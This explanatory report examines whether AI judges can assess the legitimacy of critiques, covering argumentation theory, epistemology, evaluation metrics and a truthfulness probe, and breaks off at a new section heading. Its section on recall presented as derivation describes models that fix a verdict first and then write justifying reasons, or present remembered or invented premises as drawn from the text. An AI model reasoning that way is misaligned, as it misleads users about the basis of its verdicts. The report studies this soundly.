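# Can an AI Model Judge Whether a Critique Is Legitimate, and When Should It Replace Human Judgement?

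## What it means to judge a critique

A critique is a set of objections to a claim or argument, and to judge a critique is to decide whether those objections hold. Editors, referees and moderators do this as part of their jobs. Readers of online arguments now also paste a post and a reply into chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and ask whether the reply is fair. The underlying language model often has only the two texts and what it retained from training. Whether that is enough depends on the objection.

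Suppose the author of a post cites a trial and claims that a programme distributing bed nets against malaria averts one death for every $4,000 it spends. Another $2 million, the author concludes, would therefore avert 500 deaths. A critic replies with four objections:

- The next dollar may do less than the last one did.
- The journal has retracted the trial that the author cites.
- The government distributed nets there this spring.
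- The money should go to animals instead.

The programme, the trial and the figures are fictional. The arithmetic is correct, since $2,000,000 divided by $4,000 is 500, so the dispute is about the inputs and what the result is supposed to show.

### Four tests

A legitimate critique passes four tests. It represents its target fairly, which means the author claimed, or plainly relied on, what the critic attacks. Its premises are true. Its inference is valid, meaning the premises support the critic's conclusion. Finally, it is relevant, so the target's conclusion loses support if the critic is right.

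The word "valid" should be read loosely here. Logicians reserve it for arguments whose premises, if true, guarantee the conclusion, and few objections to a post about malaria are meant to do that. *Inductive Logic I*, a textbook chapter, grades arguments that aren't meant to give this guarantee as strong or weak, depending on how probable the premises make the conclusion, and notes that new information can change the grade. An objection passes the inference test when its premises support its conclusion as strongly as the critic claims.

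The diminishing-returns objection passes all four tests. The author never wrote that every dollar buys the same protection, but the step from $4,000 per death averted to 500 deaths averted depends on that premise, so the critic may fairly attribute it to the author. An average over past spending also does not determine the cost of averting the next death. A programme that began in the villages with the most malaria might have to pay $8,000 per death averted in the remaining ones, and $2 million would then avert 250 deaths. The critic wrote only that the next dollar "may" do less, which the reasoning supports, but it does not establish that the true number is below 500.

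Whether the journal retracted the trial is a matter of record. If it did, the author has lost a source, and the damage depends on how much the post's argument relies on that trial. Van Eemeren and Garssen's *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice* describes multiple argumentation, in which several independent arguments each support the same standpoint. Someone who opposes paper cups because they harm the environment, and also because they cost too much, still has a case if one of those reasons fails. Similarly, if the bed-net post cites three other trials, the retraction may change little. If the $4,000 figure rests on the retracted trial alone, the author has no support left for it, though the figure could still be right.

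The critic who mentions the government's nets assumes, without saying so, that the new money would pay for nets in homes that already have them. If the spring distribution reached nearly every household, the programme's extra nets would avert far fewer than 500 deaths. If it reached only one household in five, they might avert nearly that many, and the objection would be weak even if the fact behind it is true.

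The objection about animals fails the relevance test if the author is only predicting deaths, because the nets would avert just as many whether or not animals have the better claim on the money. But a post like this one is usually also an appeal for donations. If the context makes that plain, the author is implicitly recommending a donation, and the objection is directly relevant to that recommendation.

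A single verdict on the whole reply could mislead. Suppose the critic confused the trial with another one, which the journal did retract, and the government's nets did reach most homes. Calling the reply "legitimate" would then endorse the false claim that the trial was retracted, while calling it "not legitimate" would dismiss two sound objections. A score of two good objections out of four could also mislead, because it might suggest that the post is half right, when the diminishing-returns objection is enough by itself to leave the figure of 500 unproven. The critic's objections are a case of multiple argumentation, in which each objection holds or fails independently of the others.

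*Justifying Practical Reasoning*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, describes software built on this kind of separation. The Parmenides system displays a government's full case for a policy, then takes readers through a series of screens where they can object to the values the government is pursuing, the claimed consequences, the choice of this action over alternatives, or the description of the present situation. Officials can then see which part of the case people rejected. A reader deciding what to believe after a dispute over bed nets likewise needs a verdict on each objection, along with the part of the post it applies to.

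### Theories of argument quality

The four tests draw on three bodies of work on what makes an argument good. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi et al., 2017) surveyed existing theories and combined them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes this taxonomy as the one researchers most commonly adopt. The taxonomy has three branches: logical quality (cogency), rhetorical quality (effectiveness in persuading an audience) and dialectical quality (reasonableness, or how far the argument helps resolve a disagreement).

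Cogency is the branch closest to legitimacy. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) divides it into three parts: local acceptability (whether the premises are worthy of acceptance), local relevance (whether they support or attack the conclusion), and local sufficiency (whether they are enough to justify it). These correspond roughly to the tests of truth, relevance and inference, but acceptability differs from truth in a way that matters for AI judges. A premise can deserve acceptance on the evidence at hand and still be false, as the cited trial would for a reader who had not heard of the retraction. Someone who judges from the text alone can often assess whether a premise is acceptable but cannot determine whether it is true.

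Cogency does not cover fair representation, because an argument taken by itself has no opponent to misrepresent. The requirement comes from pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam. The theory treats argumentation as an exchange between two parties trying to resolve a difference of opinion. They drew up ten rules for such a "critical discussion" and defined a fallacy as a breach of any of them. Under the standpoint rule, as van Eemeren and Garssen explain it, a critic may not attack a position that the other party never put forward, which would be a straw man. Under the unexpressed-premise rule, a critic may not falsely attribute an assumption to the author, and the author may not disown an assumption that the argument needs. The bed-net post's author therefore cannot answer the diminishing-returns objection by saying,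 "I never said that costs were constant."

Ordinary arguments leave so much unstated that this rule is hard to apply. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of the 2003 claim that "we should invade Iraq to depose Saddam". An opponent who answers that Saddam has no weapons of mass destruction is guessing at the goal behind the proposal, and the proponent may have had a different one. ICAR's *Rules*, a reference entry from a French research laboratory, reproduces Levi Hedge's stricter precept of 1838 that nobody should attribute the consequences of a doctrine to a person who hasn't expressly avowed them. Read literally, this precept would go too far, because a critic may legitimately reject a claim by showing that it has an absurd consequence. But the critic should not report the absurdity as something the author believes.

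The concluding rule covers what each side may infer at the end of a discussion. Failing to defend a claim does not prove its opposite. Van Eemeren and Garssen give the example of someone who reasons that Ecstasy must be harmless because nobody can prove it harmful. A critic makes the same mistake by concluding that bed nets do not work because the journal retracted the trial.

The philosopher Douglas Walton offered a way to find objections worth testing. He catalogued argumentation schemes, common patterns of reasoning that give provisional support to a conclusion, and paired each with critical questions that could overturn the argument. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of a person who skips sunscreen because "Dr. Smith" thinks it unnecessary in May. This is an argument from expert opinion, so the critical questions are whether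 Dr. Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree, what exactly he said, and whether his claim fits the known evidence.

For arguments about what to do, Atkinson and colleagues report four questions from Walton, which ask whether there are other ways to reach the goal, whether the action is possible, whether the person has other goals that matter, and whether the action has other consequences that matter. They expanded these to sixteen, partly by adding questions about whether the circumstances are what the proponent believes. The government's spring distribution answers one of the added questions, and the animals objection answers Walton's question about other goals. In *Evaluating practical reasoning*, Walton also groups the possible attacks into those on a premise, those on the link between premises and conclusion, and counter-arguments from outside the argument. The type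 of attack is a good guide to what a judge must check next. The retraction attacks a premise, diminishing returns attacks the link, and the plea for animals is a counter-argument.

A question is weaker than an objection. It is easy to ask "Has anybody retracted the trial?" about any trial, and a critic who only asks has not yet shown anything. Atkinson and colleagues therefore require the critic to propose an unfavourable answer, which the proponent must then rebut.

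*An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* argues that the schemes are neither effective nor truly justified as a standard of evaluation, in part because Walton gave them no foundation in a theory of knowledge. Van Eemeren and Garssen similarly concede that the ten rules are heuristic and that following them does not lead mechanically to the right result. In the bed-net dispute, a list of critical questions can prompt a judge to ask about net coverage in the district, but the judge has to find the answer elsewhere.

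### Politeness, popularity, persuasiveness and motive

None of the four tests mentions tone. "The journal retracted your trial, you fraud" contains an insult and a factual claim. A moderator may have good reasons to remove the insult, but it has no effect on whether the claim is true. The 2017 taxonomy places appropriateness of language on the rhetorical branch, separate from cogency. Courtesy can even get in the way of criticism, since ICAR observes that people anxious to preserve a relationship find it harder to voice and develop disagreement.

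A critique's popularity is also not evidence that it is legitimate. Four hundred readers who approve of the critic's reply have not checked the journal. But agreement among people in a position to know is evidence about a premise, which is why Walton's questions about expert opinion include whether other experts agree. If ten malaria researchers confirm that an extra dollar buys less protection in that district, a judge should give their agreement weight.

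Persuasiveness is harder to keep apart from legitimacy, because people who set out to rate one tend to rate the other. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that, for 100 arguments from an existing collection, general quality ratings correlated most strongly with effectiveness, the rhetorical dimension. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, found that ratings also correlated with length. They trained a simple statistical model to predict expert ratings of 304 arguments from debate websites, on a scale from 1 to 3, using only features of the text. Always guessing the average rating gave a mean error of 0.45 for overall quality. Using only measures of length cut the error to 0.36, and adding seven more groups of features, including style, evidence and word choice, did not reduce it further. Longer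 arguments may contain more reasons, so the correlation doesn't prove bad judgement, but Wachsmuth and Werner took it as grounds to question the validity of the ratings. An AI system trained on such ratings could learn to favour length.

A critic's motive matters less than online arguments suggest. Van Eemeren and Garssen teach their students to ignore whether one party is a Democrat and the other a Republican, or whether a grudge from a divorce lies behind the quarrel, and to look only at what each party has publicly committed to. Hedge likewise held that no one may accuse an opponent of hidden motives. One of the questions about Dr. Smith was whether he might be biased, but this is compatible with their view, because motive matters when readers have to take someone's word for something. If the bed-net critic works for a rival charity, that has no bearing on the argument about diminishing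 returns, which readers can follow without trusting the critic. It does matter if the critic asks readers to take it on trust that the government distributed nets in the spring, unless the judge can check that independently.

### Where the definition comes under strain

A critic can be right about the conclusion for a bad reason. A fifth objection might read: "The programme will not avert 500 deaths, because charities always lie." Even if the programme would avert only 250, the objection fails because its premise is false. A judge who approves it because its conclusion is true has assessed the conclusion instead of the reasoning. A critic can also correctly expose a retracted source behind a figure that better studies would confirm. A judge should therefore say separately whether the objection holds and whether the author's conclusion survives it. A model may merge the two answers if its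 training already favours a verdict on the conclusion.

Relevance has degrees, so a verdict on a critique should include how much the conclusion would change. Suppose the critic points out that the trial's actual figure was $3,980 per death averted, not $4,000. The correction is true, it represents the author fairly, and it validly implies that $2 million would avert about 503 deaths instead of 500. It passes the relevance test because it bears on the conclusion, but no sensible reader would change their mind about the programme. A judge who marks it only as legitimate gives it the same label as an objection that halves the estimate of deaths averted.

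Calvo Figueras and Agerri faced this problem when they assembled almost 5,000 critical questions about real debates and online comments. Their annotators, who were journalists and fact-checkers, labelled each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid. An unhelpful question was a proper question but unlikely to challenge any argument in the text, and about 23% of the questions fell into this group. Even after three rounds of work on the guidelines, agreement between two annotators was only 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No language model given the same task scored above 0.1 in agreement with people. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.57 when it only had to match a new question to one that people had already labelled.

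*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difficulty in building the system that won a competition on the same data. A small model chose three questions out of eight candidates, and 59.3% of its choices were useful, compared with 55.9% for a random choice and 93.5% for the best possible one. These percentages are approximate because they come from an automatic comparison with human-labelled questions that left about a quarter of the questions unscored. The judge models in the two studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and most were small even then, so the results are poor evidence about current systems. They are better evidence that deciding whether a point matters is difficult for both annotators and models.

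The definition fits disagreements about values least well, because it requires true premises, and evidence can't show whether a premise about values is true. "The money should go to animals" may rest on factual claims that a judge can examine, such as how many hens $2 million would free from cages. It also rests on a view about how much a hen's suffering counts against a child's death. Atkinson and colleagues quote the philosopher John Searle, who held that perfectly rational people with perfect information would still disagree, because they can have inconsistent values that are each rationally acceptable. A judge can identify the value at issue, check the facts around it and test whether the critic applies it consistently. But a judge that marked the objection "false" would be taking a side while appearing to check a fact, so disputes over values limit how much of this work anyone can automate.

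### What a language model has to work with

A language model is a program that calculates the probability of each possible next fragment of text, given the text so far. Developers set its parameters, the numbers used in this calculation, by training it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model produces an answer by selecting one fragment after another. When a person asks it to evaluate a claim, an argument or another text, it acts as an AI judge.

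Training leaves the model with a large store of factual information, which researchers call parametric knowledge and this report calls model memory. When the model answers from memory, it has no source to consult, often cannot tell where it learned something, and can produce a false detail as fluently as a true one. Its memory also contains nothing about events after its training data ends. It probably includes a famous retraction from ten years ago, but not one that a journal announced last month, and almost certainly not a net distribution in a single district this spring.

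The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a web search or a database and gives them to the model before it answers. If the software finds the journal's notice, the model only has to read and apply it, but a search can also return the wrong trial or an unreliable page. A closed-book judgement is made without retrieval, from reasoning and model memory alone. A closed-book judge can work through the diminishing-returns objection by reasoning, but it cannot find out that way what a journal or a government did. A judge that lacks the fact and cannot look it up can abstain, which means returning "unresolved" instead of a verdict.

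### How researchers score a judge

Studies of AI judges use a few measures, and the same judge can score well on one and badly on another. In a hypothetical test of 100 objections, human annotators consider 80 sound and 20 unsound.

| Annotators' label | Judge returns "sound" | Judge returns "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (80) | 76 | 4 |
| Unsound (20) | 12 | 8 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here 76 plus 8 out of 100, or 84%. That is only four points above the 80% a judge would get by approving every objection without reading it.

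A false positive is a case that the judge wrongly puts in the category under test. If that category is "sound", the judge has 12 false positives because it accepts 12 of the 20 bad objections, a false positive rate of 60%. The choice of category is a convention. In fact-checking research, "positive" often means "this claim is false", so a false positive is a true claim judged false.

Macro F1 corrects for lopsided tests like this one. For each category, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts in that category that are right, and recall is the share of the category's true members that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

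F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "sound", precision is 76/88 and recall is 76/80, which gives an F1 of 0.90. For "unsound", precision is 8/12 and recall is 8/20, which gives an F1 of 0.50. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.70, so the smaller category counts as much as the larger one. The score of the judge who approves everything falls to 0.44.

Some judges return a score, such as a 70% probability that the objection is sound, and let the user choose the cutoff. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such scores rank objections. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen sound objection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring averages 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

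Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Of the objections that a well-calibrated judge rates 90% likely to be sound, about 90% are sound. A judge can rank objections well and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives every sound objection 90% and every unsound one 80%, it has a ROC-AUC of 1, but none of the objections it rates at 80% are sound. On the invented test, a judge that answers "80%" to everything is perfectly calibrated overall but does not distinguish between objections. Calibration matters most when people plan to accept the confident verdicts and pass the doubtful ones to someone else, because that arrangement fails if the judge is confident when it is wrong.

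In tests of argument quality, all of these measures depend on human labels. The three experts who rated the arguments in Wachsmuth's 2017 collection agreed only moderately. According to Wachsmuth and Werner, their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement comparable to kappa, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, and on five of the 15 dimensions one expert was further from the majority's rating than the simple statistical model was. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* attributes such conflicts to differences in background, experience, personality and values, and finds them even in judgements of whether an argument is logically well formed. A researcher can use a journal's notice instead of annotators' opinions to label an objection about a retraction, but there is no equivalent for an objection whose force is a matter of degree. In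 such cases, part of what a study counts as the model's error may be disagreement among the annotators.

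## What reasoning alone can settle

A closed-book judge cannot look up facts, but it can reason, and users sometimes ask it to settle a dispute "from first principles". The idea goes back to Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*. Aristotle defined a demonstration as a deduction that produces scientific knowledge, and he required its premises to be "true, primary, immediate", better known than the conclusion, and causes of it. A primary premise cannot be derived from anything more basic. Aristotle argued that such premises must exist, because otherwise every proof would need another proof, and so on without end, or the proofs would run in a circle, which would show only that if a thing is so, then it is so.

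In the looser, everyday sense, someone who reasons from first principles works a problem out from basic facts and definitions instead of citing an authority. Applied to a critique, this means deriving a verdict from definitions, logic, mathematics and stated premises, without looking anything up. The stated premises may be false, whereas Aristotle required true ones. He accepted that a deduction can be valid without meeting his conditions, but denied that it then yields scientific knowledge. An AI judge that repeats the bed-net post's division is deducing from a stated premise, so its result is only as accurate as the $4,000 figure it starts from.

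### A priori and empirical justification

A person has a priori justification for a claim if understanding it, or thinking it through, is enough to give them a reason to believe it. Empirical, or a posteriori, justification requires observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* illustrates the difference with pairs of claims. Anyone who understands the words can see that all bachelors are unmarried, but not whether American bachelors pay a different rate of tax. Similarly, reasoning can show that two plus two is four, but not whether two quarts of one liquid added to two quarts of another make four quarts, because some liquids, such as water and alcohol, make slightly less. People need experience to learn what "bachelor" and "quart" mean, but that experience isn't their evidence for these claims.

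In the eighteenth century, David Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* drew a similar line between "relations of ideas" and "matters of fact". "Three times five equals half of thirty" is a relation of ideas, and denying it leads to a contradiction. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is a matter of fact. Denying it involves no contradiction, so thought alone cannot show that it is true. Hume held that thought alone cannot reveal causes either. Even a perfectly rational Adam, seeing water for the first time, could not have inferred from how clear and fluid it was that he might drown in it. Likewise, a judge cannot work out how many deaths a bed net prevents just by thinking about the idea of a bed net.

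Hume still thought mathematics helped a great deal in applying what we learn from experience. We learn a law of motion from experience, then use geometry to work out the right dimensions for the parts of a machine. In the same way, we can learn from trials how many deaths are averted per thousand nets, then use arithmetic to estimate the number for a district.

W. V. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), objected to any sharp line between analytic statements, which are true in virtue of their meaning, and synthetic ones, which also depend on the facts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, philosophers have sometimes used "analytic", "necessary" and "a priori" interchangeably. Many now keep them apart, since they hold that water is necessarily H2O although only chemistry could reveal it. Quine argued that people test their beliefs against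 experience together, not one at a time. When an observation conflicts with those beliefs, people can choose which one to give up, and "no statement is immune to revision". Some people had even challenged the logical law that every statement is either true or false, hoping to simplify quantum mechanics.

But Quine thought that some beliefs are easier to revise than others. A walk down Elm Street could easily make someone give up the belief that there are brick houses on it, while very little would make anyone revise logic. That difference of degree is enough for judging critiques. Someone has to check whether a journal retracted a trial, just as someone has to look for brick houses on Elm Street, but dividing 2,000,000 by 4,000 takes only reasoning.

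A priori reasoning can also go wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, always opens a losing door from the other two. Two times in three, the prize is behind the unopened door the contestant did not choose, though both unopened doors seem equally likely to many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also reports an argument by John Hawthorne that outside evidence, such as its author's bad record, can undermine even a careful proof. An AI judge's record on similar problems therefore matters even when a dispute involves no facts about the world.

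### Why a closed-book verdict is conditional or recalled

These distinctions support an argument about what a closed-book judge can do:

1. Reasoning transmits support from premises to conclusions.
2. Most contested posts turn on contingent facts, which are facts that could have been otherwise.
3. A closed-book judge gets such facts only from the text or from model memory.
4. Its verdict on such a post is therefore either conditional on the text or rests on recall.

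A model gives a conditional verdict when it says, "If the trial found what the post reports, the estimate follows." If it says, "The estimate is unsupported, because the journal retracted the trial," the verdict depends on the model's recall. But if the model knows about the retraction only from the critic, that verdict is also conditional, because it assumes the critic is right about the retraction.

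The claim that reasoning transmits support comes from the theory of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives the example of Ted, who reads on his phone that the temperature is −30°C and concludes that he has never been out in such cold. He has a reason to believe the conclusion because he has a reason to trust the phone and sees what follows from its reading. If the phone is wrong, reasoning carefully from its reading will not correct the error.

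A verdict can also be less certain than each of the facts it depends on. If it needs five independent facts and the judge has a 90% chance of being right about each, the chance of being right about all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%.

A valid inference can fail to pass any support from its premises to its conclusion. The same entry describes someone who sees a girl who looks just like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and then concludes that she is not Jessica's identical twin, Jocelyn. Her looks are a reason to think she is Jessica only for someone who already has a reason to rule out Jocelyn. A judge would make the same mistake if it reasoned that a post looks like the charity's other posts, so the charity wrote it, so it is not a forgery. A passport would be independent evidence that the girl is Jessica, and a copy of the post on the charity's own website would be independent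 evidence that the charity wrote it, but a closed-book judge cannot check the website.

In mathematics and logic, reasoning does much more than pass on what somebody observed. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to understand, but proving it required far more advanced techniques. Philosophers have also proposed a few contingent truths that people can know a priori, such as "I am here now", but these are not the kind of thing people dispute in posts. For ordinary contingent facts, reasoning can still only pass on what somebody observed.

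The claim that most contested posts depend on such facts is a generalisation from what people argue about, such as what a study found, what a politician did or how much a programme costs. It has exceptions. A post about the Monty Hall puzzle depends on probability once its author has stated the host's rules, and some posts depend on values. The claim is also about whole posts, while a judge should assess each objection separately. The bed-net post depends on facts about malaria, but a judge can assess the objection about diminishing returns without knowing any of them. The argument therefore still leaves many objections about inference that a closed-book judge can assess.

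A judge that can't find a contingent fact in the text or recall it directly might still infer it from other facts it remembers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how models recall facts, considers a model that cannot directly answer where the band Oasis played its first show. The model might remember that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there, and that the club hosted early gigs by new bands, and correctly infer that the show was at the Boardwalk. But even together, these remembered facts make the Boardwalk only a good guess.

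Memory is only as reliable as its sources. The Stanford entry on a priori justification treats memory and testimony as ways of passing on justification that came from elsewhere. A language model's recall resembles testimony from texts that it usually cannot identify. This hardly matters for widely known facts, such as that people sleep under bed nets, but it matters more for a detail from a single trial. Experiments are needed to find out how often models recall such details correctly.

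The conclusion therefore needs two qualifications. First, many verdicts are both conditional and recalled, because the judge takes some facts from the post and others from memory. Second, a post that contradicts itself cannot be entirely true, whatever the facts are.

### Contradictions, arithmetic and impossible magnitudes

Defenders of closed-book judging can grant all this and reply that many bad arguments can be refuted without outside evidence. A post may announce a survey's results on Monday and state that the survey begins the next day. It may report a poll in which each person chose one answer but the answers add up to 130%, with nothing to explain the total. It may conclude that a policy is safe because nobody has proved it harmful. Reasoning can expose each of these faults, and a critic who points one out has a legitimate objection even if nobody checks a source. This is the best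 case for a reasoning judge, because readers can follow every step themselves.

Consider a post that reports a gift of 2 million bed nets to a town of 50,000 people. That is 40 nets for each resident:

2,000,000 / 50,000 = 40

If two people share a net, 25,000 nets would cover the town, so the reported number is 80 times what it needs. If the post also said that the charity gave residents one net for every two people and had none left over, it would contradict itself, and no further fact could make all of it true. Without that addition, the arithmetic rules out only an ordinary distribution. It is logically possible for a charity to give each person 40 nets, but it would be absurd because of how people use nets, which the judge knows from memory.

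Magnitude checks often mix calculation with background knowledge in this way. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher discussed in the Stanford entry, gives the example of a person who has learned to judge distances by eye. Just by imagining it, she can tell that two marks nine inches apart would be further apart than the front and back legs of an ant. She has never measured an ant's legs, and she isn't working from definitions. Williamson uses cases like this to argue that the difference between a priori and empirical knowledge is not very significant. They also show that an AI judge can make a check without searching and still depend on what it learned in training. Such a check is usually safe to rely on, because the background fact is common knowledge and the margin is very large. An objection that 0.6 nets per resident is too many would need much better information.

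The arithmetic also doesn't show what went wrong. The author may have typed two extra zeros, since 20,000 nets would be 0.4 per resident, close to one for every two people. The population may be the misprint. Or 2 million may be the total for a region of 4 million people, supplied by truck from a depot in the town. The charity may also have invented the number. Quine's point about revision applies here. The figures conflict with what people know about nets, so something must be revised, but the conflict alone doesn't determine what.

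A critic may therefore write, "These figures imply 40 nets per resident, so the post must be wrong or leave something out." That objection is legitimate, but it doesn't show that the charity is lying or that the nets did nothing. If the regional total is the right explanation, the author has described the delivery badly, but the case for donating may be unaffected. A judge that separates the objection from the conclusion would accept the objection and return "unresolved" on whether the charity delivered 2 million nets, which a single delivery record might settle.

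### Surprising claims

Few surprising claims are as extreme as 40 nets per person. Most are unlikely but possible, and probability theory gives a way to work out how much that should count against them.

Suppose a post reports that malaria deaths in a district fell by 90% in a single year. Judging by past programmes, this happens in 1 district out of 100. Suppose also that someone posts such a report in 90% of the districts where it is true, and in 5% of those where it is false, because of error or exaggeration. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the strength of the evidence:

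odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if true / chance of the report if false)

The odds before the report are 1 to 99. The report is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 18 to 99, or a probability of 18/117, about 15%. The same report would make a less surprising claim quite credible.

| Probability before any report | After one report | After two independent reports |
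|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |

Even if deaths in the district really did fall by 90%, a judge that has seen only the post would not be wrong to give the claim a 15% chance. Rounding that down to "false" would be a mistake. About 15 out of 100 such reports would be true, so a judge that called them all false would be right 85% of the time but would reject every real success. A critic can legitimately object to the post as evidence by writing "this would be extraordinary, and the post cites no data", but would claim too much by writing "this cannot have happened".

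A second report raises the probability to 77% only if it is independent of the first. Two posts that copy the same press release count as one report, and a closed-book judge may be unable to tell that they share a source.

A closed-book judge also has to take the starting figure of 1% from memory, and that figure may be out of date. Hume observed that past experience gives certain information only about the particular objects and period it covered, and that extending it to new cases is an assumption. If a much better insecticide came into use after the model's training data ended, a 90% fall might now happen in 1 district out of 10. The judge would still start from 1%, so even with correct arithmetic it would reach 15% instead of 67%.

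### Recall presented as derivation

An AI judge can present a remembered fact as if it had derived it from the text. Suppose it answers, "The trial covered very few villages, so its estimate is imprecise, and therefore the post's figure of $4,000 is unreliable." The steps are reasonable, but if the post does not mention how many villages the trial covered, the model either recalled that detail or made it up. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the last will miss the problem, which is in the first premise. The reader can verify a derivation by reading the post, but needs another source to verify a recalled premise.

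Experiments confirm that a model's written reasoning can serve mainly to retrieve facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2025 on factual questions, with and without a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer. Most of the questions, such as one asking for the tenth king of Nepal, required no derivation. Reasoning still made correct answers more likely. The traces rarely contained multi-step deductions and tended to list candidate answers, related facts or plans for searches the model could not run. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong king without a trace but the right one after listing the others.

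Some of the benefit did not depend on the content of the trace. When the researchers replaced it with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, the model answered 26.2% of one set of questions correctly, up from 20.6% without reasoning. Related facts in the trace helped further, but false ones could hurt. On another set, 71% of the final answers were correct when every fact in the trace was true, compared with 32% when at least one was false. Hard questions may produce both false facts and wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap when they compared traces for the same question. A false fact in the reasoning behind a verdict is therefore a reason to doubt the verdict, even if the rest of the answer reads well.

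*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes reasoning to recall stored knowledge from mathematical reasoning. Telling models to think step by step slightly improved their recall but did not help with mathematics. A model that is good at proofs may therefore not be equally good at recalling stored knowledge.

More seriously, a model may settle on its verdict first and write the reasons afterwards. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such a verdict a "pre-committed answer". It describes two faults to look for when researchers steer a model towards a wrong answer: false premises that support the answer, and true premises from which the answer does not follow. A judge of critiques is supposed to catch both in other people's arguments.

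But models do not always work this way. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after each step of their reasoning and asked for an answer. The models already had the right answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the cases that ended correctly. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) ran a similar check on a model trained to answer medical exam questions and ruled out the simple account that the model chooses an option and then writes a justification for it. These results are good evidence that written reasoning can contribute to an answer. They do not show that the premises came from the text, since a model can also reach a verdict gradually by recalling one fact after another.

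Users can test whether a judge is reasoning from the text by changing the text and asking again. If the judge derived 40 nets per resident from the post, doubling the town's population to 100,000 should lower its answer to 20. If it still calls the trial too small after the user edits the post to say 500 villages took part, it is probably relying on memory or a fixed opinion of the trial. Users can also ask the judge to list its premises and mark each as coming from the text, a definition or memory. The judge may label some of them wrongly, but readers can check the ones marked "text" against the post. Any factual premise missing from the post needs a source.

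## Judging factual claims from memory

If a judge recalls a premise from memory, such as "the journal retracted this trial", the reader needs to know how often such premises are right. Researchers test this by asking models to judge factual claims without search and comparing their verdicts with those of fact-checkers or reference works. Accuracy varies enormously with the kind of claim. A small model can be almost perfect at telling true from false statements about which country a city is in, yet barely better than chance on claims that professional fact-checkers chose to investigate.

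### Three ways to get a verdict

The simplest way to get a model's judgement is to ask it whether the claim is true. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, gave models ten worked examples, told them to call a claim false if any part of it was wrong, and had them write a sentence or two of explanation before answering "TRUE" or "FALSE". One can also ask for a number, such as the probability that the claim is true. The model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, so when it answers "90%", it may not be right nine times in ten.

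Researchers can also skip the written answer and read the probabilities the model assigns to the claim's tokens, or fragments of text. After "The city of Zürich is in", a model might give "Switzerland" a probability of 0.9 and "Austria" 0.01, which makes the true sentence 90 times as probable as the false one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a claim gives its sequence probability. But this number also depends on how common the wording and the subject are, so a true sentence about an obscure village can easily be less probable than a false one about Paris.

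The third way is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a claim is true. Activations are the numbers that each of the model's layers computes for every token. The probe learns from labelled examples, and training it does not change the model. The researcher needs access to the activations, which people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a website do not have.

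### How INTRA works

Vazhentsev and colleagues designed a probe called INTRA, short for Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment. It calculates a score for a claim in three steps.

It begins by pooling the tokens. If a claim y has tokens y₁ to y_N, and h_l(y_i) is the list of activations for token i at layer l, INTRA computes a weighted average for the layer:

h_l(y) = Σ_i α_l,i × h_l(y_i)

α_l,i = exp(θ · h_l(y_i)) / Σ_k exp(θ · h_l(y_k))

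The probe learns θ in training. Tokens whose activations line up with θ get more weight, and the weights sum to 1. In the sentence about Zürich, a good probe might put most of the weight on "Switzerland", because that word determines whether the claim is true.

A simple classifier at each layer then turns the average into a probability that the claim is true:

p_l = σ(W · h_l(y))

Here W is another set of learned weights, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

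Finally, INTRA adds up the results from the middle layers:

INTRA(y) = Σ_l β_l × q(p_l) + b

The function q puts the layers on a common scale, since a value of 0.7 may be unusually high at one layer and ordinary at another. The weight β_l determines how much a layer counts, and b is a constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 32 layers, the sum runs from layer 11 to layer 22. The middle layers together gave an average ROC-AUC of 77.7, where 50 is chance, compared with 74.4 for layer 16 alone, 65.3 for the earliest layers and 68.0 for the last ones.

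### Easy claims and contested claims

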